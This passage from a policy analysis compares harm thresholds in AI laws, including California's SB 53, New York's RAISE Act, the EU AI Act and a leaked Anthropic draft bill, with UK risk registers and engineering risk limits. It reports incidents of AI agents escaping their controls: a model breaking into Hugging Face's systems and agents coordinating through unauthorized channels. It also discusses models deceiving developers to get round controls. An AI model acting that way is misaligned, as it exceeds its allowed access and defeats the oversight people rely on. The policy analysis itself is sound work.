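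| Two stated exceptions | Information that is publicly available elsewhere in similar form, and lawful activity of the federal government |

The act sets a threshold for severity but, like OpenAI's definition, none for probability. One developer could therefore decide that a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of such harm isn't a material risk, while another would report it.

Deaths and serious injuries count equally. An explosion that badly hurt 51 people and killed nobody would meet the threshold, while a poisoning that killed 50 would fall just short. The dollar threshold covers only property, whether tangible or intangible. Most of the cost of the CrowdStrike outage was interrupted work, and lawyers could argue about whether lost business is lost property. New York's version excludes falls in share value. If a hack cost a company $200 million to repair and took $5 billion off its stock market value,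 only the $200 million would count there.

The list of behaviours excludes more incidents than the numerical thresholds do. If a criminal gang used a model to attack a payment network and approved each step, the damage could exceed $1 billion without meeting the definition, because the model had human oversight and never evaded anyone's control. The list also excludes most honest mistakes. An AI agent that crashed millions of computers by installing a faulty update would not have committed a cyberattack or any of the four crimes, although a model that crashed them deliberately might have.

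### The single-incident rule

The single-incident rule is practical because an incident has a date and a place, so a developer can report it and an official can investigate it. Without the rule, the combined losses from everyday AI-assisted fraud might make every popular model count as a catastrophic risk.

But the rule can exclude very large harms. If a model helped 30 unconnected poisoners who each killed 40 people, 1,200 people would die without any incident reaching the threshold. The act also doesn't define "incident". If one AI agent used the same software flaw to steal $3 million from each of 500 banks over six weeks, the $1.5 billion loss would count as catastrophic if the thefts were one incident but not if they were 500. The rule also leaves out harm that builds up without an incident, such as a gradual loss of human control.

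### Lower triggers for reporting

SB 53 sets lower thresholds for when a developer must report a problem to the state. It calls these problems critical safety incidents and defines four kinds.

| Event | Least harm that triggers a report |
|---|---|
| A catastrophic risk comes about | More than 50 casualties or $1 billion, on the natural reading |
| Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorized access to a model's weights | One death or bodily injury |
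| A developer loses control of a model | One death or bodily injury |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this | None, if the deception shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased |

The developer has 15 days to report to California's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. One law can use several thresholds, from more than 50 casualties to no casualties at all. Low thresholds make sense for reporting, because a report takes little effort and disasters are too rare for anyone to learn much from them.

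They also fit the law's purpose. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and others, explains that SB 53 is meant to produce evidence about AI risks that later policy can draw on. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, but they design the precautions and choose the capability thresholds in it. The state checks what they say, but SB 53 does not forbid the release of a dangerous model.

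The law is meant to gather evidence, but its triggers have surprising gaps. If nobody was hurt, the theft of a model's weights would not count as a critical safety incident. Nor would a loss of control that did $900 million of damage, unless the model had also deceived its developer. If someone used a model to make a nerve agent that killed 40 people, the developer could argue that it had nothing to report, because nobody had stolen the model or lost control of it.

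The legislature expected parts of the act to go out of date. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. This annual review covers the computing-power threshold for frontier models, but not the casualty threshold in the definition of catastrophic risk.

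### How the figures moved

SB 53 replaced a stricter California bill, SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024 and Newsom vetoed. That bill used the term "critical harm" and set the dollar threshold at $500 million, but gave no number for "mass casualties". It had no general single-incident rule, since it counted damage from either one cyberattack or a series of them. It also covered other grave harms of comparable severity. Newsom objected mainly that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models, regardless of how people used them.

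New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, by the law firm Hunton, gives the act's threshold for critical harm as 100 or more people dead or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damage. Barrett and colleagues based their threshold of 100 deaths partly on the RAISE Act, and it matches this earlier version of the act.

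Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it. According to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), she opened negotiations with a text almost identical to SB 53, and legislators bargained for some additions. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeats California's definition of catastrophic risk almost word for word. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026, has the same definition.

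| Text | People | Property or money | Single-incident rule | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, vetoed 2024 | "Mass casualties" | At least $500 million | No | No release if the risk is unreasonable |
| RAISE Act as passed, 2025 | 100 or more | At least $1 billion | No | No release if the risk is unreasonable |
| SB 53, 2025 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | Yes | Publish, assess and report |
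| RAISE Act as amended, 2026 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | Yes | The same, with 72 hours to report |
| Illinois act, 2026 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | Yes | The same, with 72 hours to report and a yearly outside audit |

New York's second version halved the number of people in the threshold, which on its own would tighten the law, but it also changed what developers must do. Under the first version, as the law firm Willkie (2025) summarizes it, a developer could not release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Under the second, a developer must publish its precautions and follow them. The earlier texts also covered crimes of recklessness or gross negligence, which would have included some accidents, while the later ones list only murder, assault, extortion and theft.

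No legislator seems to have explained publicly why the figures are 50 and $1 billion. The findings in SB 53 mention hacking, biological attacks and loss of control but give no reason for either number, and New York's findings don't either. Hochul complained that the original RAISE Act imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). That is a reason for having a precise definition, and her wish to match California explains why New York took this one. In Illinois, Senator Mary Edly-Allen's argument for acting "before a preventable catastrophe occurs", reported in Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen advances critical AI safety measure to address catastrophic risks, increasing transparency*, explains the law but not the number. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz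 gives the most believable account, which is that the thresholds were a compromise between people worried about AI, who wanted them lower, and industry, which wanted them higher.

The two figures are roughly consistent. A billion dollars divided by 50 people is $20 million each, and the US Department of Transportation values preventing one death at around $13 million. By the same arithmetic, OpenAI's 2025 definition implies something like $100 million per person. SB 53 also counts serious injuries, so its threshold for people is probably somewhat easier to reach than its threshold for property. This comparison doesn't show that either figure is set at the right level.

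New York and Illinois mostly copied California's definition, so its use in three states is little evidence of a consensus. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reports that Newsom invited other states to treat the law as a blueprint. A common definition saves developers from running three sets of assessments, but it also means that any mistake in California's wording now appears in all three laws. New York and Illinois require their agencies to recommend updates to the whole act, from 2028 and 2029, so a review of the harm figures is more likely to start there than in California.

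### Words instead of numbers in the European Union

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets no casualty threshold. It defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models that has a significant impact on the EU market. The impact can come from a model's reach, or from actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and the harm must be able to spread at scale. This definition covers losses of freedom that California's misses, and the harm need not come from a single incident. But it is too vague to determine whether an attack that killed 60 people would be large enough.

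In practice, much of what the law covers depends on other rules. The AI Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, which is a tenth of California's computing threshold. The Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025 to help developers comply, names four risks that they must always assess: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It also tells them to consider whether a harm would be difficult or impossible to reverse, which covers part of what Ord means by permanence. Developers then define their own risk tiers in terms of capabilities and decide which are acceptable. The company therefore again mostly sets the threshold for harm, although it has to justify its choice to a regulator.

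The AI Act is much more specific about events that have already happened. Serious incidents include the death of one person, serious harm to someone's health, serious damage to property or the environment, a breach of fundamental rights obligations, and a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The Code sets deadlines for a first report, from two days for infrastructure to 15 days for damage to property. A few hypothetical events show how the two systems differ.

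| Event | California | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| A developer loses control of a model and one person suffers a minor injury | Report within 15 days | Probably no report |
| A poisoner kills 40 people with a model's help | Arguably no report | Report within 10 days |
| Thieves copy a model's weights and hurt nobody | No report | Report within 5 days |
| A developer loses control of a model, which does $900 million of damage | No report, unless the model also deceived its developer | Report within 15 days |

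California is stricter in the first case because any bodily injury counts. The European rules cover more of the other cases without a numerical threshold, because no one has to decide how many deaths make a catastrophe before reporting a death.

### Anthropic's draft federal bill

In October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, which used the California figures in a very different kind of rule. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the draft would let the federal government block a model's release or use only if the risk was foreseeable and imminent, involved more than 50 people dead or seriously injured or more than $1 billion in damage, and came from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The draft's definition of catastrophic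 risk, quoted in Novara Media's *Rogue AI Must Threaten 50 Lives Before Being Shut Down, Anthropic Suggests* (2026), includes the single-incident rule. Officials would also have to show that no alternative could prevent the catastrophe.

The procedure would have several steps.

1. An independent evaluator, which the developer could pay, examines the company and its models.
2. If the evaluator finds an imminent risk of this kind, it tells the Commerce Department within 72 hours.
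3. The Commerce Department makes its own detailed case to a federal court in Washington.
4. The judge decides every question without deferring to the department or the evaluator, and must consider the harm that a blocking order would do to the developer, its users and the public.

According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), no other federal body could suspend a model's development, release or internal use. The draft would also override some state rules on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

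Anthropic had earlier described the power more broadly. In June 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the government to have the legal power to block dangerous releases. Axios judged in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) that this idea went far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering. In its accompanying proposal, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic applied the power to models with "a significant risk of catastrophic harm" and promised safeguards against its misuse. The draft bill's test is considerably narrower, because a risk can be significant without being imminent.

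### From reporting threshold to minimum for intervention

In SB 53, the harm figures determine which dangers a developer has to write about. If a figure is slightly wrong, the result is some unnecessary paperwork or a missing page, and the developer can still take precautions against smaller harms. Under the draft bill, the government would have to prove harm of at least that size before it could act, so a court could not block a model likely to kill 40 people, however strong the evidence.

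Expected harm shows how odd the results could be. Suppose that one model would almost certainly help 20 different people carry out poisonings that killed ten victims each, for a total of 200 deaths. Another has a 5 percent chance of leading to one attack that kills 60 people, an expected harm of three deaths. Only the second could meet the severity test, because no single poisoning kills more than 50. (It might still fail on likelihood or imminence, in which case the government could block neither.)

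Uncertainty also matters more in court. Forecasts of an attack's death toll could easily be off by half a step on Richardson's scale, or about a factor of three. That error is tolerable in a published risk assessment, but a judge who wanted to be confident that the toll would exceed 50 might require a best guess of about 160, so that the low end of the range was still 50. The burden of proof could thus roughly triple the threshold in practice.

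The imminence test creates a timing problem. Someone who learns from a model how to make a pathogen may need many months in a laboratory to produce it, so the attack is not imminent on the day the model is released. By the time it is imminent, the attacker already has the instructions, and nobody can recall the model's weights if the developer has published them.

Whether a low threshold is strict or lenient therefore depends on the threshold's legal effect. Another bill in the Illinois General Assembly, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), would free developers from liability for "critical harms" that they didn't cause intentionally or recklessly, provided that they had published safety documents. Lowering that bill's threshold would give companies more protection, because more harms would qualify for the exemption.

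### The critics and the company's answer

TechSpot joked that killing 49 people and doing $999 million of damage apparently wasn't a problem. This objection is weak on its own, since any threshold has a number just below it. It is stronger against a threshold for intervention than against one for reporting, because the draft would stop other agencies from suspending the model in response to the 49 deaths.

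The more detailed criticisms concern the conditions around the number. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) compares the draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July. Hashim finds Anthropic's version much weaker because it has no standards or licences for evaluators and makes dangerous models very hard to block. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expects evaluators to compete by offering the least bothersome audits at the lowest price. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode points out that the judge would have to consider the harm from blocking a model but not the harm from leaving it available. He thinks the bill would probably make a court order harder to get than under existing law. Hashim does credit the draft with good provisions on company security,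 containment failures and automated AI research.

*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints a statement answering the critics from Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team. Cimino said that the threshold came directly from California law, that companies would remain liable for harm, and that the government would keep its other powers, including national security authorities and export controls. He argued that the power to halt a model is substantial, so courts should guard it against abuse, but that the bar must not be so high that nobody uses it. He promised to revise the wording on state laws and conceded that it was "probably time to re-evaluate thresholds".

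The worry about abuse is reasonable. Huxiu's *一份秘密草案背后，AI巨头的野心藏不住了* (2026), an article on a Chinese business news site, reports that the federal government banned Anthropic's systems and labelled the company a national security risk after it refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for surveillance and lethal weapons. Anthropic won in court but suffered heavy losses. That experience gives it good reason to want a judge involved.

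Citing California law is a much weaker defence. California's legislators chose the figures for a disclosure law, and their vote doesn't justify using the same figures to limit what the government may stop. Some people thought SB 53 was too modest for the whole country even as a disclosure law, and Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argued this almost a year before the leak. Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) complains that the bill would let technology companies dictate acceptable body counts. That is unfair in that California's legislators chose the number, but the complaint fairly attributes its new use to technology companies.

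Cimino also compared the emergency procedure with how officials handle urgent workplace dangers. Mowshowitz replies that workplace accidents are ordinary dangers, whereas some mistakes with advanced AI could be permanent. He adds that under workplace safety law a judge can issue a temporary order without notifying the employer, and he wants AI rules to work the same way, with the model taken offline before the case is argued. The comparison also counts against the draft because, under the same law, a danger is imminent if it could reasonably be expected to cause death or serious physical harm to even one worker. If 50 people must be in danger before a court can stop an AI model, the standard for AI is much more permissive than the one for workplaces.

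### The break-ins of 2026

*Trust but Verify*, by Singer and colleagues, reports that during the year models exploited previously unknown software flaws and gained unauthorized access to outside databases. In the best-known case, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face's systems. Yet Huxiu notes that no publicly disclosed AI safety incident has reached the draft bill's threshold.

If the draft had been law when the Hugging Face break-in came to light, the Commerce Department could easily have shown that the danger came from a listed source, since a model had escaped its controls and attacked another company. After one such break-in, another was foreseeable. But the department would have struggled to show enough harm, because nobody reported 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

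That alone would not have ruled out a blocking order, because the draft refers to the risk of harm, not to harm already done. The department could have argued that a model able to get into Hugging Face might next get into a hospital network. But it would have had to show that such an attack was imminent, that it would pass one of the two figures by itself, and that no other measure would prevent it. Although the break-in was good evidence that the model could escape, it gave little indication of how much damage the model would do next time. A judge who applied the draft literally would probably have refused the order.

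The state reporting rules might have missed the case as well. Because the break-in caused no death or injury, it would have met SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident only if the model had deceived OpenAI in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. Under the European Code, it would probably have counted as a serious cybersecurity breach, reportable within five days, if the rules cover a model still in testing. Singer and colleagues say California still needs to ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and the Hugging Face case supports their view.

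OpenAI restricted Astra that summer because of the model's abilities, not a predicted death toll, which suggests a better way to write a blocking power. Cimino similarly said that Anthropic's bill aimed to block a model that has "dangerous capabilities and insufficient safeguards", and a law could use that test. Legislators would still need a harm threshold to decide which capabilities are dangerous, but they could set it in advance. The Commerce Department would then not have to prove in an emergency that there would be more than 50 victims.

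## How British authorities grade disasters

British authorities were grading disasters by size, and limiting the risk of them from industrial sites, before any AI company had written a safety framework. The government's National Risk Register ranks the emergencies that the country should prepare for. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety, has a numerical limit on the risk of a mass-casualty accident that an industrial operator may impose on its neighbours. Neither was designed for AI, but both put numbers on the part of the scale that Google DeepMind left to society.

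### Five levels of impact

The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026*, the public version of a classified assessment, came out on July 14. Officials write it mainly for people who plan for emergencies, and they score the impact of each risk from 1 to 5. The previous edition, *National Risk Register* (2025), gives these example bands for deaths, casualties and cost.

| Level | Deaths | Casualties | Cost |
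|---|---|---|---|
| 1, minor | 1–8 | 1–18 | Millions of pounds |
| 2, limited | 9–40 | 17–80 | Tens of millions |
| 3, moderate | 41–200 | 81–400 | Hundreds of millions |
| 4, significant | 201–1,000 | 400–2,000 | Billions |
| 5, catastrophic | More than 1,000 | More than 2,000 | Tens of billions |

(The small overlaps between casualty bands are in the original.) The bands seem unchanged in the new edition. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* describes a moderate risk in that edition as one with up to 200 deaths, up to 400 casualties and a cost of hundreds of millions of pounds.

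Some harms that American law calls catastrophic rank fairly low on this scale. An attack that killed 51 people would meet California's threshold but reach only level 3 for deaths, and one that badly injured 51 people and killed nobody would reach level 2 for casualties. OpenAI's 2025 definition of severe harm, which begins at thousands of people dead or gravely injured, starts close to level 5. The definition's dollar figure is roughly ten times the cost at level 5.

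The National Protective Security Authority, the part of the intelligence service MI5 that advises organizations on protecting themselves from terrorists and hostile states, has a separate scale. The outside reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case drew on it and settled on a range of 100–1000 deaths, which overlaps levels 3 and 4 of the Register.

Officials assess a disaster's impact on seven things: human welfare, public behaviour, essential services, the economy, the environment, security and international relations. According to the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register*, a failure of the water supply moved up to level 5 this year because its effects on essential services looked much worse than before. The new edition also has an entry for interference in democracy, a harm that a threshold based on deaths and dollars would mostly miss.

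The top level begins just above 1,000 deaths and has no upper limit. A chemical attack that killed 1,500 people, a pandemic that killed half a million and the extinction of humanity would all score 5. The upper limit of each lower level is about five times that of the level before it, and at that rate the scale would need nine more levels to cover the deaths of all 8.2 billion people.

Emergency planners lose very little by this. They use the Register to decide which stockpiles and response teams to maintain, and no stockpile would help after extinction. Officials also leave out the extremes on purpose. For each risk, they write a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version after excluding highly unlikely ones. Under an older method paper, which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) published, there must generally be evidence that a scenario has at least a 1-in-100,000 chance of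 happening in the next year. For an attack, it is enough to have credible evidence that someone has the intent and the ability to carry it out, and that the country is vulnerable to it.

An asteroid impact that wiped out humanity would be too unlikely to pass this test, since Ord puts the existential risk from all natural causes together at about 1 in a million a year. Existential risk from AI would pass easily on his estimate of 1 in 10 over the century. Spread evenly, that is about 1 in 1,000 a year, or 0.5 percent over the five years that the Register uses for accidents and natural hazards. The Register has no entry for this risk, which would score 2 out of 5 for likelihood and the maximum for impact.

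### AI as a chronic risk

The government separates acute risks, which are discrete events that need an emergency response, from chronic risks, which gradually weaken the economy, national security or people's way of life. It classes AI as chronic, along with climate change and antimicrobial resistance. The Register covers only acute risks (95 in 2026), while the government's *Chronic risks analysis* (2025) covers 26 chronic ones. The 2025 Register explains that the usual assessments of probability and impact work less well for systemic and enduring risks, so AI has no score of its own.

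AI does enter the Register through other risks. Whoever is responsible for an entry must show how chronic risks could make that risk worse, for example how AI could make cyberattacks faster and easier to launch. The 2026 edition also adds a "digital resilience failure", which draws on the CrowdStrike outage. Infosecurity Magazine reports that officials put the likelihood of such an outage at from 1 percent to more than 25 percent, and its impact at from moderate to catastrophic.

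Listing events rather than causes makes sense for planners, because a hospital without power needs the same generators no matter who cut the supply. But it leaves out any event that only AI could cause. In February 2026, a member of Parliament asked whether the next edition would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI. The minister Dan Jarvis answered in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the science department's separate AI risk register already included them.

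Events the following summer made this arrangement harder to defend. *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026), a ministerial statement to Parliament, describes incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and the government's own AI Security Institute in which AI agents went beyond what their operators intended. In one case, hundreds of agents coordinated for several days through channels they were not meant to have. Such an incident fits the government's definition of an acute risk because it is a discrete event that needs a quick response.

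The government has already begun to prepare for it as one, committing £115 million to two programmes, one on AI biosecurity and one to build the capability to respond to incidents with AI agents. According to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), a major incident of this kind could unfold faster and spread more widely than those governments usually plan for. An entry in the Register would at least require officials to write down a scenario and estimate how many people it could kill.

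### The figure from Canvey Island

The Register ranks emergencies but sets no limits on the risk anyone may create. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) sets such limits for industrial accidents. Its 2001 policy document, *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, divides risks into unacceptable, tolerable and broadly acceptable. Workers should not normally face a risk of death above 1 in 1,000 a year. The limit is 1 in 10,000 a year for members of the public when someone else imposes the risk on them. HSE regards a risk below 1 in a million a year as broadly acceptable for both groups.

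HSE separately treats an accident that kills 50 or more people at once as intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. The number of people is almost the same as in California's law, but HSE counts only deaths and also considers how likely the accident is.

The figure goes back to a decision about the industrial installations at Canvey Island on the Thames. Analysts studied the risk that a major accident there posed to people living nearby, and Parliament discussed the reports. Ministers decided that the risk was just tolerable after improvements. HSE based its criterion on that level of risk, and an official advisory committee later endorsed the limit for the transport of dangerous substances.

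This criterion has a stronger basis than the harm thresholds in AI law, because elected ministers examined a real danger to a known group of people, after a public debate, and took responsibility for judging it small enough to accept. Nobody has done that for AI. But HSE warns that the criterion applies directly only to major industrial installations and may not suit a burst dam or a crush at a sports stadium. AI resembles an industrial installation much less than a dam does.

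HSE advises against most significant housing developments near hazardous plants where a resident's risk of death would exceed 10 in a million a year, a tenth of its usual limit for the public. It is stricter here because refusing permission for unbuilt houses costs much less than altering existing houses and plants. An unreleased AI model is somewhat like an unbuilt house. Its developer has paid for the training, but no customers depend on it yet and nobody has copied its weights, which is an argument for a stricter limit before release than afterwards.

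### F–N curves

A single limit for "50 or more" deaths applies equally to an accident that kills 50 people and one that kills 5,000. To distinguish them, engineers use an F–N curve, a graph with the number of deaths, *N*, along the bottom and the yearly frequency, *F*, of accidents that kill *N* or more people up the side. The curve can show how often such accidents occur or how often they may be tolerated.

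For example, a plant might have two possible accidents. One would kill 10 people and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year. The other would kill 100 and has a 1 in 20,000 chance. Only the second would kill at least 100 people, so *F*(100) is 0.00005. Both would kill at least 10, so *F*(10) is 0.001 + 0.00005 = 0.00105.

A regulator can draw the limit on the same graph:

*F*(*N*) = *C* / *N*ᵃ

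The constant *C* sets how strict the limit is overall, and the exponent *a* sets how quickly it tightens as accidents get larger. If *a* is 1, an accident that kills ten times as many people must be ten times rarer. If *a* is 2, it must be a hundred times rarer. A higher *a* expresses greater aversion to large accidents. When *a* is 1 there is no extra aversion, because deaths multiplied by the permitted frequency always equals *C*.

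HSE's criterion fixes one point on the line, 50 deaths at 1 in 5,000 a year. With *a* = 1, *C* = 50 × 1/5,000 = 0.01. The imagined plant passes at 100 deaths (limit 0.0001) but narrowly fails at 10 deaths (limit 0.001). Its owner would have to make one of the accidents a little less likely.

A plant can also exceed the line while meeting HSE's other limits. Suppose that a plant's only possible accident would kill all 500 of its neighbours and has a chance of 1 in 10,000 a year. Each neighbour's risk is at the limit for the public, and the accident is less likely than 1 in 5,000. But the line's limit for 500 deaths is 1 in 50,000, and the chance of this accident is five times that.

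### Extending the line to extinction

The formula works for any number of deaths, so the table extends it to the whole of humanity. This is only an illustration, since HSE has never proposed such a limit. Both columns match HSE's figure for 50 deaths.

| Deaths | Yearly limit with *a* = 1, *C* = 0.01 | Yearly limit with *a* = 2, *C* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 2 million |
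| 1 million | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 2 trillion |
| 8.2 billion | 1 in 820 billion | 1 in 1.3 × 10²⁰ |

Even the milder limit for extinction, 1 in 820 billion a year, is about 800,000 times lower than Ord's estimate of the natural risk humanity has always faced. No test could show that an AI system met such a limit, and neither could any historical record, since the universe is only about 14 billion years old. A regulator who took the limit literally would therefore have to ban any system that could conceivably cause extinction.

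HSE's limit for individuals gives a completely different result. If an event that would kill everyone has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening each year, each person's annual risk from it is also 1 in 10,000, which is just within the limit for the public. HSE's two limits therefore differ by a factor of 82 million when applied to extinction. They are consistent enough for a chemical plant with a few hundred neighbours, but they don't give a usable limit for a danger to everyone.

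The extended line is also flawed because HSE applies its criterion separately to each industrial activity, such as one company's site or one pipeline. If ten sites are each at the limit, the country faces ten times the risk allowed for one. That may be bearable when an accident kills 50 people, but for extinction, only the combined risk from all developers matters.

The line is also smooth, so it cannot represent Parfit's view that extinction is far worse than the death of 99 percent of humanity. With *a* = 1, the limits for those two outcomes differ by about 1 percent, and with *a* = 2 by about 2 percent. A regulator who agreed with Parfit would have to add a separate rule for extinction and could not use the accident figures to choose it.

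Ord's estimate for AI, about 1 in 1,000 a year, is ten times HSE's limit for individuals, the more lenient of the two limits. The comparison is loose because his figure covers more than extinction. But someone who puts the chance of everyone dying at even a fifth of his figure believes that AI developers are imposing a risk that HSE would not normally tolerate from a factory.

### Probability limits for AI

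In 2024, Koessler and colleagues recommended risk thresholds that would work much like HSE's limit. Companies have been slow to adopt them. Anterola and colleagues looked for industry-wide figures in 2026 and found them only for cyberattacks.

British-style limits would restrict companies more at lower severities. In the earlier biological example, the company accepted a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 that an attack would kill 1,000 people, so it could release a model that made the attackers ten times likelier to succeed. But with *a* = 1 and *C* = 0.01, the limit for 1,000 deaths is 1 in 100,000, which the attackers would reach without AI. If the limit covered only the risk that the model added, as HSE's covers the risk from the plant, the model could at most double the attackers' chance of success.

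*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett and colleagues, 2026) defines severe harm without a probability limit. It judges how much rigour a safety case needs by a method from the car industry, which grades a hazard by its severity, how exposed people are to it and how well they could control it. A model that worked on Search, Android and Chrome would have high exposure, and the reviewers were unsure that oversight would work, so they wanted very strong evidence. This method is easier to apply than a probability limit, but the company can't use it to decide how much remaining risk would be too much.

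Critics of probability limits usually object that nobody can estimate the probabilities. A House of Lords Library briefing mentions theoretical routes to losing control of AI but describes both the likelihood and the impact as uncertain. The Register's method would not help much. Officials assess the likelihood of attacks over two years, and a limit of 1 in 100,000 a year amounts to 0.002 percent over that period. Their lowest likelihood band covers everything below 0.2 percent, which is a hundred times the limit, so placing an attack that kills 1,000 people in that band would not show whether it is within the limit.

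Nuclear regulators heard much the same objection. In its document on the tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations, HSE recalls that many experts thought the risks too uncertain to quantify and too difficult for most people to grasp. It published an account anyway, on the recommendation of Sir Frank Layfield, because it believed the public ought to know about important industrial risks. The parallel is limited because engineers can test a valve thousands of times and calculate what happens if it fails, while the risk from AI depends partly on what attackers want and on models that change every few months.

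A better reply is that HSE calls its figures guidelines to interpret with common sense, and expects operators to start with recognized good practice whatever the risk estimates are. An AI regulator could do the same. Narayan told Parliament that existing security measures and thorough monitoring would almost certainly have prevented the summer's incidents, so developers have plenty to do before anyone needs a reliable probability.

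A limit can also be useful to someone who knows only some of the numbers in the calculation. Suppose AI agents escape their controls three times a year. For the yearly chance of an escape that kills 1,000 people to stay below 1 in 100,000, fewer than 1 in 300,000 escapes could be that deadly. The incidents of 2026 all happened in testing or development, and most escapes of that kind may be nearly harmless, but it is hard to see what evidence would support a figure that low. A regulator could ask the developer for that evidence without having its own estimate. It would need to know how often agents escape, though, and in October the Cabinet Office said only that the government would look at how to identify and report near misses.

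## Severity scales built by AI risk researchers

While British officials worked upwards from the emergencies they knew, researchers who study global disasters started with the largest ones and asked how small a disaster could be and still count. *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), edited by Nick Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković, covers dangers ranging from asteroids to nuclear war. It names one amount of damage that is clearly too small to count and another that is clearly large enough, but sets no exact threshold between them. On the book's website, the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford research centre that Bostrom then led, gives the lower amount as 10,000 deaths or $10 billion, which a major earthquake might cause. Baum's (2009) review of the book gives the upper amount as roughly 10 million deaths or $10 trillion.

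The two amounts differ by a factor of 1,000, a far narrower gap than the one Google DeepMind left to society. Even the lower amount is above most thresholds in AI rules. It is far above California's 50 casualties and the low thousands at which OpenAI's 2025 definition of severe harm begins. Bostrom and Ćirković required the damage to be global as well as serious, which makes sense in a book about dangers to the whole world, but a legislature has no such reason to ignore a disaster confined to one city.

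The line can also be a share of the population, which keeps pace as the population grows. Grey and Segerie use one for the middle of their three tiers:

- Individual and local risks harm particular people or communities.
- Catastrophic risks affect about 10 percent of the world's population, but humanity can eventually recover.
- Existential risks would permanently prevent humanity from reaching its full potential.

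Grey and Segerie take their top tier from Bostrom and Ord, and it includes permanent disempowerment by AI systems as well as extinction. The middle tier, catastrophic risk, is less clear. Its threshold is 10 percent of the world's population "affected", a much weaker condition than "killed", and someone who lost a job to automation could count. Grey and Segerie's own examples also fall below the threshold. They include a cyberattack that cripples one nation's financial system, though only India and China have a tenth of the world's people. An attack that harmed 20 million people would be too large for the local tier, which they describe as reaching hundreds of thousands, and too small for the catastrophic tier.

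### Six levels and a Fibonacci rule

Engineers in the nuclear and space industries use probabilistic risk assessment to trace each route from a fault to a disaster and estimate the chance of every step. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, turn the method into a workbook for AI systems. An assessor reviews a system's abilities, knowledge and connections to the outside world, writes scenarios in which each could lead to harm, and gives every scenario one of six severity levels.

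| Level | Deaths, at least | Damage, at least | Some of the examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, marginal but non-trivial | 1 | $10 million | A bad multi-car crash |
| 2, tragic | 20 | $200 million | A plane crash |
| 3, severe | 700 | $7 billion | The September 11 attacks, Hurricane Katrina |
| 4, devastating | 40,000 | $40 billion | The Iraq War, Brexit |
| 5, extreme | 3.5 million | $35 trillion | The Second World War |
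| 6, globally catastrophic | 500 million | $400 trillion | A third world war |

The numbers of deaths come from the Fibonacci sequence, in which each number is the sum of the two before it (13, 21, 34, 55, 89, 144 and so on). Level 1 ends at 21 deaths. Multiplying by the next number in the sequence gives the end of the next level, and rounding gives the figures in the table:

- 21, rounded to 20
- 21 × 34 = 714, rounded to 700
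- 714 × 55 = 39,270, rounded to 40,000
- 39,270 × 89 = 3,495,030, rounded to 3.5 million
- 3,495,030 × 144 = 503,284,320, rounded to 500 million

Each level is therefore wider than the one below. On Richardson's scale, level 1 covers 1.3 steps and level 5 covers 2.2. Wisakanto and colleagues explain that harm from AI can cascade through society, from a local incident to a threat to civilization. That supports using levels that widen, but gives little reason to use Fibonacci numbers in particular. They chose the starting point so that the levels would fall at practical sizes. Wide levels suit uncertain forecasts but hide improvements. For example, a safeguard that cut an attack's death toll from 3 million to 50,000 would leave the attack at level 4.

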